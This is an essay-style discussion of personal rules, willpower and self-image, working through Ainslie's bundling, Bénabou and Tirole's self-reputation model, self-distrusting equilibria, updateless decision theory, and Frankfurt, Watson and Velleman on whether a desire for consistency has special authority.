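The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people resist impulses with personal rules, such as smoking only after meals or writing five pages a day. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) build on his work and adopt his definition, which says that a personal rule lets someone resist an impulse while he still feels it and is free to act on it. A student who gives her phone to a friend at eight o'clock isn't using a personal rule, because by nine she can't use the phone even if she wants to. With a personal rule she keeps the phone, so it is not obvious why she would obey the rule.

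Ainslie's explanation starts with people choosing a whole series of rewards at once. Take the man who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, and suppose that every day he can have either £50 immediately or £100 two days later. If he considers only today's choice, the £100 is worth £33.33 to him now, so he takes the £50. If one decision had to cover six days, taking the £50 every time would be worth 50 + 50/2 + ... + 50/6 = £122.50 to him now, and waiting every time would be worth slightly less, 100/3 + 100/4 + ... + 100/8 = £121.79. With a seventh day, the totals are £129.64 and £132.90, so he would rather wait.

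This effect, known as bundling, works because the man already prefers to wait in every choice more than a day away. Waiting today loses him 16.7 in discounted value, and each choice from the third day onwards gains back about 3 or 4. Bundling doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference. At a daily factor of 0.7, the £100 is worth 98 per cent as much as the £50, whether he makes one choice or a thousand together.

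But nobody makes the man decide for the whole week. By his present standards, his best plan is to take the £50 today and wait every day after that, which is worth 149.6. Tomorrow the same plan will appeal to him again, so he will never start waiting. Ainslie thinks the man can't easily believe in this plan, because what he does today is his best evidence of what he will do tomorrow. If he takes the £50 "just this once", he has reason to expect he will take it next time too. The man's forecast of his own behaviour affects what today's choice is worth to him, and today's choice changes the forecast, a loop Ainslie calls recursive self-prediction.

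Over seven days, waiting on all of the last six is worth 19.9 more to him now than never waiting on them. He gains 16.7 by taking the £50 today, so he will hold out only if a lapse would lower his expected chance of waiting on each later day by at least 84 percentage points. With thirty choices, a fall of 23 points is enough. A rule that covers years of choices can therefore work even if each choice is fairly weak evidence about the next.

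The man must also be unsure of what he will do. If he knew there would be exactly thirty choices and knew his own preferences perfectly, he could work out that he would take the £50 on the last day, when he has no later choices to protect. The choice on the day before would then have no effect on the last one, so he would take the £50 that day as well, and so on back to the present. Ainslie and his colleague John Monterosso similarly argue that when a smoker is trying to quit, today's cigarette matters as a precedent only while it is uncertain whether she will smoke later. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette now. She also has hardly any reason to refuse it if the angel says that she will never smoke again after today.

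Professor Procrastinate used his self-knowledge differently. He treated the 30 per cent chance that he would write the review as a fact he had to plan around and could not change. On Ainslie's account, writing this review would raise his chance of writing the next one, and recognising that could give him a motive to write this one.

Kirby and Guastello tested part of this account in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, they found two sums such that the participant preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by ten days. They then offered the first choice again and said that it would come up four more times at ten-day intervals, and that participants would be free to choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters also suggested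 that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion had made a difference. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent chose to wait.

The last result fits bundling well. The gap between 84 per cent and a third suggests that most people don't treat a free choice as if it decided the later ones, at least for sums of money in a laboratory. The experiment also didn't show why some participants switched. They may have feared setting a precedent, or the list of dates may have made them think further ahead. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested their own explanation, which is that people protect their reputation with themselves.

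### A reputation with oneself

People build reputations with others because others can't see their motives. The student can remember how tempted she was, so it is less clear why she would need to infer her strength of will from her actions. Her actions are easier to establish than her feelings, which Bénabou and Tirole argue people remember badly. They cite evidence that calm people have trouble recalling the force of hunger, pain or craving, and that people's memories of their own motives tend to flatter them.

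Their model covers two days, each with a morning and an afternoon. The numbers here are only illustrative. On Saturday morning, the student can watch television, which is worth 30, or start a problem sheet. If she starts, she decides in the afternoon whether to finish. Finishing brings a later benefit of 100 but takes effort that counts as a loss of 30. Giving up halfway brings a benefit of 40 with no loss. On Sunday she faces the same decisions with a new sheet.

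Immediate effort and pleasure seem greater to the student than they are. In the morning, television feels worth 50. In the afternoon, the effort feels like 50 if she is strong-willed and 65 if she is weak-willed. Finishing brings 60 more than giving up, so on Sunday afternoon, with no later test ahead, a strong-willed student finishes and a weak-willed one gives up. She finds out which she is only when the craving comes, and by the next morning she has forgotten how strong it was. She can remember what she did, although she may forget a lapse.

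On Sunday morning, starting the sheet is worth 70 to her if she is strong-willed and 40 if she isn't. She starts only if she thinks the chance that she is strong-willed is at least one in three, since a third of 70 plus two thirds of 40 is 50.

Suppose she is weak-willed, but on Saturday morning she thought she was equally likely to be weak-willed or strong-willed. On Saturday afternoon, finishing the problem sheet feels 5 worse than giving up. But if she gives up and remembers it on Sunday, she will conclude that she is weak-willed, because a strong-willed student would have finished. She will then watch television on Sunday and get 30, when even half a problem sheet would have given her 40. If she is more likely than not to remember the lapse, the expected loss from giving up is greater than 5, so she finishes the sheet, as a strong-willed student would.

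She finishes because she has some confidence in herself and doesn't want to lose it, though her will is no stronger than before. This works less well when she has less confidence. Suppose she believed on Saturday that she had only a one-in-four chance of being strong-willed. If weak-willed students always finished on Saturdays, she would learn nothing from a finished sheet. On Sunday she would still put her chance below the one in three she needs to start, so she wouldn't. Bénabou and Tirole show that a weak-willed student in this position finishes only some of the time. With these numbers, and a perfect memory for lapses, she finishes two times in three, which makes a finished sheet just enough evidence to raise her estimate to one in three.

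Outside control can interfere with this. If strict parents had made the student finish on Saturday, the finished sheet would be no evidence of her will, and on Sunday she wouldn't try. Bénabou and Tirole find that such control helps on balance when a person has very little confidence, because she wouldn't have tried anyway. It harms someone with moderate confidence and makes no difference to someone with plenty.

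The model also explains why people keep records that don't force them to do anything. Some households keep the money for rent and the money for fun in separate envelopes, although nothing stops them from raiding the rent. In a survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 37 per cent of respondents set themselves a detailed budget, and 45 per cent of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. An envelope or a diary makes a lapse harder to forget. A diary can work even if the student doesn't write down her lapses. If she makes an entry whenever she finishes, and recording a false success is more trouble than it is worth, she can read a blank page as a lapse.

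Bénabou and Tirole considered a simpler theory, in which the student knows exactly how strong her will is and punishes herself for a lapse by giving up on later occasions. They rejected it partly because it allows infinitely many equilibria, and partly because she could skip the punishment. Carrying it out would only make things worse, so she and her later selves would do better to forget the lapse. In Bénabou and Tirole's own model, she can't dismiss a lapse so easily, because it has changed what she believes about herself.

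It is debatable whether this belief amounts to a self-image. The student acts to avoid finding out that she is weak-willed, which looks much like living up to an image. But in the model she cares about the belief only because it will affect what she does on Sunday. If the game ended on Saturday, she would give up without regret. Bénabou and Tirole contrast their work with models in which a person enjoys thinking of himself as generous, say, and acts to keep up the impression. Their own model requires only that the student have beliefs about herself and update them from her conduct. A student who also took pride in finishing things would have a further motive, which would remain on Sunday afternoon.

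The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) models a similar bargain between a "day" self that makes commitments and a "night" self that has to keep them. The night self follows through because it wants the day self to trust it in later rounds. This requires the same two selves to reappear in every round, although each round represents a different day. If tomorrow's night self is a different player, tonight's has no reputation of its own to gain. The model therefore assumes some of the unity over time we might have hoped it would explain.

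### Selves that don't trust each other

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), an essay from a training programme for AI-safety researchers, explores what happens without assuming any such unity. It treats an agent as only a sequence of temporal instances. Each instance sees what the earlier ones did and has beliefs about how later ones will respond to what it does. It picks an action, then disappears.

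The essay calls an agent "locally rational" if every instance does the best it can, given those beliefs. We test each instance by replacing it with a different one and leaving the others as they are. The instance has done its best if no replacement would raise the total reward it expects. This is a version of the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which no player can do better by changing only her own move.

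In this game, the instances all want the same thing. They add up the rewards from every step using the same constant discount factor, so there are no preference reversals. They can still do badly, as in the following example, which is not from the essay. Every day an agent chooses an action worth 0, 1 or 2, and it discounts each further day by a factor of 0.9. Its policy is to play 1 if every earlier instance played 1, and to play 0 otherwise.

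An instance that plays 1 can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If it plays 2, it gets 2 today and nothing afterwards. So it plays 1, as does every instance after it. Each correctly expects its successors to play 1, and none can do better by switching alone, even though the total would be 20 if they all played 2.

The threat that deters the instances from deviating is not credible. If one instance plays 2 anyway, its successor is supposed to play 0, but the successor would do better to play 2, even if everyone after it went on playing 0. Local rationality allows such a threat because it requires each instance to choose well only in the situation that actually arises, and no instance ever deviates. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard from game theory, requires every player to choose well after any possible history, including histories that never occur.

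In this example, the stricter standard removes the trap. Let w be the worst total that could follow any history if all the instances met that standard. Any instance can play 2 today, and what follows will be worth at least w tomorrow, or 0.9w today. So w must be at least 2 + 0.9w, which means w is at least 20. Since 20 is also the most the agent can get, every instance has to play 2.

The essay doesn't adopt this standard, because vengeful people often carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. It suggests that a theory of identity could predict which threats an agent would carry out. The agent in the example could make her threat credible if she saw herself as someone who must never trust her later selves and was willing to suffer forever to keep them in order.

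Two of the essay's human examples show how a person can get stuck. Charlie thinks of herself as hard-working. She would get more done tomorrow if she went to bed early, but she was up late last night and has had a lazy day. She would feel guilty about resting, so she stays up again, and the next day is no better. Dean has the same self-image and also stays up late, but he does so because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he slept well tonight.

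Dean's problem resembles the formal example, and a few good mornings after early nights might cure it. Charlie already believes that sleep would help, so good mornings might not cure her problem. She stays up because of guilt, which comes from her self-image. In her case, the identity that is supposed to coordinate her present and future selves keeps them in the worse pattern.

The essay nevertheless proposes that identity is how agents come to trust themselves. It criticizes the models of Ainslie's followers as too calculating. A recovering alcoholic, it argues, doesn't usually work out how the precedent would affect her later predictions before she refuses a drink. She refuses because sobriety has become part of who she is, and drinking would throw her into a crisis.

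The essay conjectures that a shared identity can replace what game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, all know that they are, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. A temporal instance that reasoned this way would have to consider what its successor will believe about the next successor's beliefs, and so on. With an identity, it only has to respect a certain picture of itself and expect the others to respect it too. The essay compares this picture to a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can agree not to cross because each expects the others to notice it. "I don't drink" is a clearer line than "I drink a sensible amount", which leaves each evening's self to decide how much is sensible.

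The essay doesn't prove this conjecture. It only sketches what a theorem might look like: for some kinds of locally rational agent, there is an identity that all the instances "can be seen as" respecting. Reaching such a theorem would first require a proper description of the instances' beliefs about one another's beliefs and a better notion of equilibrium.

The phrase "can be seen as" may also make the result too easy to obtain. The essay's simplest example of an identity is the intention to repeat a fixed cycle of actions, and traffic lights can be seen as respecting an identity of that kind. To support the instrumental claim, a theorem would have to show that agents with an identity reach good patterns that similar agents without one miss, or reach them with less calculation. An identity plausibly does reduce calculation. With three possible actions a day, there are 59,049 ways to spend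 the next ten days, and asking "is this something I do?" is much quicker than comparing them, but a habit or a written timetable saves the same effort.

### The policy that was best at the start

If all the instances in the example could have agreed on a policy before the game began, they would have agreed to play 2. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent acts as if it had made such an agreement. It identifies the policy that would have looked best from a common starting point, before it knew which situation it would be in, and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation. An ordinary planner instead chooses the action that seems best given everything it now knows.

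The difference shows up in a standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who never lies and is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks a man for £100. If it lands heads, she gives him £10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying seems to gain him nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth £4,950 (half of £10,000 minus half of £100), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays, and so keeps an agreement with a version of itself that will never exist, the one who saw heads.

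The theory has two main versions. In the later one, the agent chooses the whole policy at once, which the self-distrust essay treats as equivalent to dynamic consistency. In the earlier one, each instance chooses only its own action, although it judges that action from the common starting point. The instances can therefore fail to coordinate. Suppose a woman who forgets everything overnight has to water one of two plants on Monday and the other on Tuesday. She can see what day it is, but not which plant is wet. The policy "left on Monday, right on Tuesday" works. But if she chooses each day's action separately, neither plant is a better choice unless she knows which one she waters on the other day.

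None of this seems to require a self-image. A program could store the policy for the plants in two lines and look up the right line each morning. The essay calls the shared "ancestor", whose preferences and design all the instances inherit, the identity that unites them. That is a reasonable use of the word, but this identity is a set of preferences and a method of choosing, which the woman can follow without caring what sort of person she is.

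Team reasoning, a theory that the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed for groups, comes closer to requiring a self-image. A member of a team asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. If the student's selves at different times are a team, Tuesday's self can study because studying is her part in what they are doing together. She has to see herself as belonging to something that lasts longer than an evening. But she could do her part without having any ideal of herself, just as a footballer can play her part in a team without admiring it.

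People can't fully follow updateless decision theory, because nobody can compare every policy for a whole life. They would also have trouble choosing the moment from which to judge the policies. The man who discounts hyperbolically favours one policy ten days before the £50 falls due and another on the day. Under the theory, he should stick to the policy that was best at the start, but the theory doesn't specify which earlier moment counts as the start.

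A self-image could help with this. "I am a saver" in effect gives the preference he has from a distance priority over the one he has with the money in front of him, and it is short enough to remember when he is tempted. A self-image thus lets a creature whose preferences reverse approximate updatelessness without much thought. An agent that discounts exponentially has less use for one, because its preferences among the same rewards don't change as they get closer. A rule of always following the preference he held a week ago could also work for him.

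### What an identity can cost

The same mechanism that keeps people to their rules can make the rules too strict. In a second version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, persevering takes more effort on some days than on others, so there is sometimes a good reason to stop. The best rule would often be flexible, such as studying every evening except when ill. They also describe a "bright line" rule that allows no exceptions. It makes a weak-willed person persevere on ordinary days, but a strong-willed person then has to persevere even when she is ill, because any lapse would look like weakness.

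In the worst case, the rule does only harm. Weak-willed people give in anyway, while strong-willed people persist even when it does them more harm than good, to prove to themselves that they are not weak. Bénabou and Tirole think that this describes misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and that such a person might be better off if she could forget her lapses. In the model, she cares too much about the present, like everyone else, and she overdoes her self-control because she fears this tendency. To an observer, she therefore seems to care too much about the future.

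A flexible rule works only if the student can later tell a real exception from an excuse. If she knows she can always convince herself that she had a headache, then even a real headache won't excuse her in her own eyes. Bénabou and Tirole predict that easy excuses have opposite effects on different people. The weak-willed give in more often, while the strong-willed become more rigid because they no longer accept their own excuses. They offer this as a new prediction for others to test, so it isn't yet evidence that people work this way.

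There is better evidence that people sometimes find their own rules too strict. Kivetz and Simonson, whose work Bénabou and Tirole cite, asked people to choose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash worth at least as much. They explained that they would only have spent the cash on something like rent, so they committed themselves to having some fun, much as other people commit themselves to saving.

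A broad identity gives a person even more to lose from a single lapse. If the student's rule is "I study on Tuesdays", missing a Tuesday only makes her doubt that she will study on Tuesdays. If it is "I always finish what I start", an abandoned novel or a half-knitted scarf counts against her too. Bénabou and Tirole point out that this gives her more reason to persevere at everything, but also makes compulsive behaviour more likely. Some people limit the damage by writing off one part of their lives, which Ainslie calls a "lapse district". A man may decide that he is hopeless about exercise, so that skipping the gym no longer makes him doubt that he can do his job. This protects his other resolutions, but he will probably never get fit.

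Living up to a self-image can also interfere with the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose the student sees herself as someone who works things out alone. This may keep her studying in the first year, when she can solve the problems by herself. In the second year she can't, and she needs to ask for help. If she keeps struggling alone because that fits her self-image, she becomes more likely to fail.

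A self-image can also outlast the reasons for a goal. People often take up a long-term goal to meet some need, such as status or a parent's approval. Some then come to identify with the goal more than with the need, so they look for better ways to achieve it and resist whatever might make them drop it. This makes them very persistent, because their commitment no longer depends on seeing benefits every week, and they may keep pursuing the goal after the need has gone. A man who became a surgeon to impress his father may still be arranging his whole life around surgery ten years after his father's death. If he gives it up, he may come to see the surgeon he was as a different person.

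Judged by that goal alone, nothing has gone wrong. But Omohundro's argument gave an agent a reason to protect its goals taken together, and the surgeon may be protecting one of his at the expense of the others. Reconsidering a goal, however, looks just like weakening. If the student tells herself in February, with a hard problem sheet in front of her, that she has outgrown chemistry, she has good reason to be suspicious. She could decide beforehand when she may reconsider, for example every June after the examinations. Leaving in June would then not count as a lapse or give her a reason to doubt her will.

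## The objection that a desire for consistency is only another desire

In February the student wants to give up chemistry, but she also wants to be someone who finishes what she starts. Ainslie's account explains how the wish to finish might win. It doesn't show that she would be making a mistake if it lost, and defenders of the deflationary claim think that nothing about the wish itself could show this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

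1. Whatever moves an agent now is a motive the agent has now.
2. Concern for their own consistency sometimes moves people.
3. When it does, it is therefore one of their present motives.
4. Present motives differ only in strength.
5. So concern for consistency has no special authority over other motives.

The argument's first steps are hard to deny. The timetable the student drew up on Sunday affects what she does on Tuesday only if she still cares then about the timetable, or about being someone who keeps to timetables. Bratman would say that she has an intention on Tuesday and not just a desire, but the intention is still part of her state of mind on Tuesday. "Motive" has a broad sense in this argument, much like "want" in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), which covers almost anything that helps explain why someone acted on purpose. A sense of duty is a want in this sense, so calling the concern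 for consistency a want is no criticism of it. The argument therefore depends on the premise about strength.

### Hume and Nietzsche on rival motives

David Hume supplied much of the argument in the eighteenth century, when he called reason "the slave of the passions". As Velleman (1996) recounts in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Hume thought that reason could influence conduct in only two ways. Someone can use it to discover that something she would want exists, or to work out how to get what she wants. The student can work out that skipping tonight's sheet would lower her chance of passing from 80 per cent to 79, but on Hume's view she cannot work out by such reasoning how much a pass is worth compared with a game of cards. If she resists the cards, some other passion must be at work, because "nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse".

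Hume also explained why this seems wrong to people. Some passions, such as a settled concern for one's own good, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. He thought we show strength of mind when our calm passions prevail over violent ones. The student can therefore study despite feeling a strong wish to play cards and hardly any wish to study.

Friedrich Nietzsche applied a similar idea to self-mastery. In *Daybreak* (1881), he lists six ways of subduing a drive, such as avoiding occasions for it, indulging it until it becomes disgusting, or associating it with a painful thought. The student uses avoidance when she gives her phone to a friend at eight. But Nietzsche denies that she decides whether to fight the drive or which method to use. In his view, a rival drive is already at work, and her intellect is only its instrument. When people think they are complaining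 about a drive, he says, it is really "one drive which is complaining about another".

Byrnes's more recent view, that urges and desires both come from the brain's reward function, is related to these ideas. All three writers explain how someone can resist an urge without a self that stands above her motives. Their explanations don't show that motives differ only in strength, and Hume's contrast between calm and violent passions suggests another difference.

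### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known modern account of how a person can side with some of her own motives against others. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants some other desire to guide what he does. The other doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls the wish that a particular desire should lead to action a second-order volition, and he calls someone without such wishes, like the second addict, a wanton. Only the first addict acts against a second-order volition when he takes the drug.

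On this account, the student's wish to be consistent might be special because it is about her other desires. She wants cards, supper and a degree, and she also wants her desire for the degree to guide her this evening.

Watson replied that a desire about desires is still a desire, and that adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The student might not care whether her wish to be guided by the degree wins, and would then be a wanton one level up. She might even wish she were less strict with herself. If a desire counts as truly hers only when a higher desire supports it, that higher desire needs support from a still higher one, and so on without end.

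Frankfurt had seen this difficulty and answered that someone can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, because her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it only meant refusing to consider any higher desires. He added that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. They usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires to act on. The student in February, for example, asks whether to continue with chemistry, and she may never ask which of her desires she would like to be moved by.

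In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that stopping need not be arbitrary. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident, rather than just bored, that further checks would give the same answer. A person can likewise stop questioning a desire once she is confident that more reflection would not uncover a conflict about it, a condition Frankfurt calls wholeheartedness. A wholehearted student might still feel like playing cards, but she would not be divided about which desire to side with. He later explained that wholeheartedness requires no extra attitude toward her desires, only that she is satisfied with them and has no tendency to change them, so the regress does not start again.

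Wholeheartedness ends the regress, but the comparison with arithmetic doesn't explain why a wholehearted desire has authority. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, whereas a wholehearted person has found only that she doesn't want to change. If the woman who plays slot machines stopped being ashamed of it, she could gamble wholeheartedly, and her wish to gamble would then have whatever standing her wish to be a careful mother has now. Frankfurt accepted that people can be wholeheartedly wicked.

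*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's response to the regress with the "procedural" response of philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, who pay more attention to how a person came to have or accept her desires. The student might have formed the wish to finish things by thinking about her life, or her mother might have drilled it into her.

Watson's main distinction is between wanting something and thinking it good, though he also cares about where a desire comes from. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that better reasons outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles she would defend as those of a good life when calm and not deceiving herself. She can reject some of these values only from the standpoint of her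 other values, so if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left.

The wish to be consistent could be one of the student's values, or it could be as foreign to those values as the squash player's rage is to his. Watson mentions people who have learned to think of divorce as wicked and still recoil from it when they see no reason to stay married. The student might recoil from dropping out in the same way. She could decide in June, rested and cheerful, that nursing would be a better life, yet stay in chemistry because quitting made her feel guilty.

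A follower of Hume could answer that to judge something good is just to have a calm desire for it. Watson disagrees, but he admits that it is hard to say what valuing is. He also holds that something that never inclined a person to act wouldn't be one of her values. So values are present motives too, and we still have to explain what gives them authority.

### A motive that plays the part of the agent

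Velleman accepts that the wish to make sense to oneself is a motive, but he thinks it can play the role of a self. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His replies become sharper and sharper until they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened, over several weeks, into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution gave his remarks their edge. Even so, he could fairly say that it was his resentment speaking and not him. Velleman thinks second-order desires and values can't play the role of a self, because a person can be alienated from those as well.

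He argues that the missing element was the part a person normally plays when she reviews her motives and backs some of them. He thinks one motive can play this part, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he interprets as the desire to do what makes sense to oneself. This desire isn't tied to any particular activity, so it can reinforce any other motive. People also can't set it aside while deliberating. If the student asks whether she should let it move her, she is asking whether that would make sense, so she is already relying on it.

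In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman illustrates this with two ways of catching a glass. When a child knocks a glass off the table, your hand may shoot out before you realise the glass is falling. When an older child lifts a glass and calls "Here, catch!", you may make the same movement for the same purpose, but you know what you are doing, and this awareness guides your hand. Velleman compares the second catch to work done under management. According to Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, he also compares acting in a way that makes sense to oneself with acting efficiently. People cannot pursue efficiency by itself, but they can pursue other things efficiently, and likewise in a way that makes sense to them.

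Such a motive could settle a conflict even if it were fairly weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on Tuesday the student's wish to play cards has a strength of 6, her wish to study 5, and her wish to make sense to herself 2. If she planned on Sunday to study, studying is the action she can readily make sense of, so it wins by 7 to 6. If she planned a card night with her friends, cards win by 8 to 5. The weakest of the three wishes can thus be enough to make her action on Tuesday match her plan from Sunday, whichever plan she made.

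This motive is distinct from a self-image. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) denies that "the self" names any single thing. He distinguishes a person's self-image, her picture of what she is like, from her capacity to understand her own behaviour, and identifies that capacity as the self that governs her actions. The capacity draws on the self-image. For example, an interest in jazz would explain going to nightclubs, so a man who knows he has this interest has a reason to go.

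The student could make sense to herself with a very simple picture of herself, such as "I am taking a chemistry degree and I planned to do this tonight". Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, points out that a person seems able to do this without anyone's help. Wanting to make sense to oneself is therefore different from wanting other people to admire one's steadiness.

Velleman finds some evidence for the motive in psychology. Prescott Lecky argued in *Self-Consistency* (1945) that all motives derive from a need for a coherent picture of oneself and the world. Velleman thinks this is exaggerated. He also draws on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their attitudes and behaviour clash. In the classic experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant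 that it was enjoyable. Those offered $1 came to believe that they had enjoyed it, but those offered $20 still found it tedious. On Velleman's reading, $20 seemed enough to explain the lie and $1 didn't, so the people offered $1 explained what they had said by deciding that they had meant it.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed instead that these people had simply inferred their attitude from their behaviour, as an onlooker would. Velleman replies that they would not have bothered to infer it unless they wanted to understand themselves. Later experiments also suggested that a motive was involved.

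Velleman acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. The experiment also doesn't make the motive look very authoritative, because the participants changed their opinion to fit what they had already done. As he notes, the new opinion could explain their behaviour only if they deceived themselves into thinking they had held it all along. The student could likewise make sense of dropping out by persuading herself that she had never cared about chemistry.

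### When making sense favours the wrong thing

Some people seem to care very little about making sense of themselves. Velleman could say that they are less fully agents, since he is describing action at its fullest and allows for marginal cases. Enoch's shmagent would then ask why anybody should want to be more of an agent. Clark argues that even if every action aims at making sense, it doesn't follow that all agents share one motive. Everyone who searches for something wants to find it, but one person may be looking for her keys and another for her dog, with no single thing that both want to find. The same applies within one person's life. The student might want her behaviour to make sense on each of her 450 evenings, but never want the three years to make sense as a whole.

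*Agency and Alienation* objects to the search for a mental state that plays the agent's role. The agent is a human being, and when a driver slams on her brakes, she is already doing something. If this is right, none of the student's motives has to play her role, and we lose the main reason to think the wish to make sense is more than another motive.

Even people who want to make sense of themselves often act against this wish. Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, imagines sitting down to grade a stack of papers and finding, an hour later, that she has only browsed the web, answered e-mails and shopped online. She might say "I don't know what I've been doing!", which seems to fit Velleman's theory, but she points out that people can predict their own weakness. In her view, they may lack proper communication between the parts of themselves. That would be a failure of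 unity, which is different from doing something they can't explain.

The woman who plays slot machines shows why the difference matters. She knows that she will go on Friday and why, and she would be surprised if she stayed at home. A wish to do what she can explain would therefore seem to favour gambling.

Lecky described an intelligent pupil who never learned to spell because he had come to define himself as a poor speller. The pupil misspells words, Lecky wrote, "for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief". On Lecky's account, the desire for consistency that keeps the pupil honest also keeps him from learning to spell. The same desire would give a miser a reason to resist a sudden impulse to pay his neighbour's rent, because doing so would be out of character.

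Velleman can reply that the gambler would understand herself better if she quit, because a life without her present conflict would be simpler. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he also allows some wishful thinking. A timid man may think of himself as brave, as long as this eventually makes him brave. These replies work best for people who are already unhappy with how they are. A contented miser has no conflict to remove, and his meanness makes perfect sense to him. Schapiro also asks why Velleman should call the timid man authentic now, rather than say he is giving up some authenticity in the hope of having more later.

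It may even be possible to disown the motive while deliberating. A woman might believe that only people's happiness gives anyone a reason to act. If someone asked her whether it matters that her actions make sense to her, she would say it matters only when it makes somebody happier. Given her beliefs, this is also the answer that makes the most sense for her to give. She relies on the motive even as she rejects it, so Velleman may be right that she can't deliberate without it. But she can still think it doesn't matter in itself, just as a man who can't climb stairs without counting them can think the counting is pointless.

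### Do motives differ only in strength?

If the strongest motive is by definition the one that leads to action, the student's wish to study was the strongest on every evening she studied. Watson points out that this definition explains nothing. But we could measure a motive's strength independently of how she acts, for example by how much she would pay to satisfy it at that moment. Two motives could then be equally strong, and we could ask whether they differed in other ways.

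Suppose the student's wish to play cards and her wish to be someone who finishes things are equally strong. The second wish is partly a wish that the first not guide her. A pill that removed her taste for cards would satisfy that part of the second wish but not the first, so the two wishes have different objects. But a gambler may wish that her conscience would leave her alone. That is also a desire about another motive, and it doesn't follow that she should act on that wish.

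Motives also differ in how long they last. The student may have no wish to play cards when she draws up her timetable on Sunday, or when her friend offers to take her phone at eight on Tuesday. If her wish to finish things still has a strength of 5 then, it is unopposed, and she can act on it to settle what she will do at nine, before the temptation arises. Over three years, this gives the wish far more influence than its strength at nine would suggest. A grudge can have the same advantage, because someone who always resents his brother can arrange never to be in a room with him.

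Finally, motives can combine in different ways. If their strengths add up, a further temptation can change the outcome. Once the flatmates offer supper, worth 3, the student's wish to finish is outweighed by 8 to 5. But better wine and livelier company may make no difference to someone who doesn't drink, because she has ruled out drinking before she compares her options. Her motive acts as a veto, much like those that Ruth and Sam had on their committee. A fear of flying can also act as a veto, keeping a man at home however cheap the ticket is, even if he thinks his fear is silly.

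The premise that motives differ only in strength is therefore false, and the deflationary argument fails as it stands. Its conclusion could still be true, because these differences, even together, don't give a motive authority. In someone with anorexia, the wish to be thin can conflict with her hunger, last for years and keep her from eating most meals, and she may still be right to fight that wish.

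A motive's role can give it a more limited authority. A club's treasurer may refuse to pay for a party the members want, and they may be wise to let him, because they also want the club to stay solvent. His authority depends on their wanting the club to continue. If they decide it has served its purpose and should close, he can't object that he would have no accounts left to balance. Similarly, "I am someone who finishes things" is a good reply to the student's wish to play cards on a Tuesday if she still wants her degree, but a poor one in June if she has calmly decided that the degree is no longer worth having.

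To claim more authority than this, a defender of identity would have to show that a motive can be correct or mistaken. Velleman's comparison with belief might help. The wish to believe what is true is also a motive, often weaker than the wish to believe what is comforting, but few people conclude that comfort is as good a guide as evidence. However, the student's belief about the boiling point of ethanol is true or false whatever she is like. Whether her conduct fits her self-image depends on which self-image she has, and her conduct could fit a bad one perfectly.

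## Where the pull of self-image might come from

If the deflationary argument is right and the wish to be consistent is one motive among others, that wish ought to have a source, as hunger does. Byrnes, who has the most detailed proposal, thinks people try to live up to a self-image because their brains reward them for approval, including approval they only imagine. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, and parts of it would be hard to test. But it would explain how a self-image could motivate the chemistry student at nine in the evening, when her degree is still two years away.

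### Approval, real and imagined

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes uses the term Approval Reward for the part of the brain's reward function that he thinks produces most of the desires people endorse. He also considers it the main source of pride and self-image.

Approval Reward works most strongly face to face. Suppose the student shows her results to Zoe, a doctoral student she admires, while they are paying attention to each other. The student immediately feels good if Zoe is pleased and bad if Zoe is disappointed. Soon the student wants Zoe to like her and what she is doing.

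The reward then spreads to similar situations. Alone at her desk the next evening, the student pictures what Zoe would think of her and feels a fainter version of the same pleasure. She can feel it whenever she likes by briefly imagining how she would look to someone she admires. Byrnes suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

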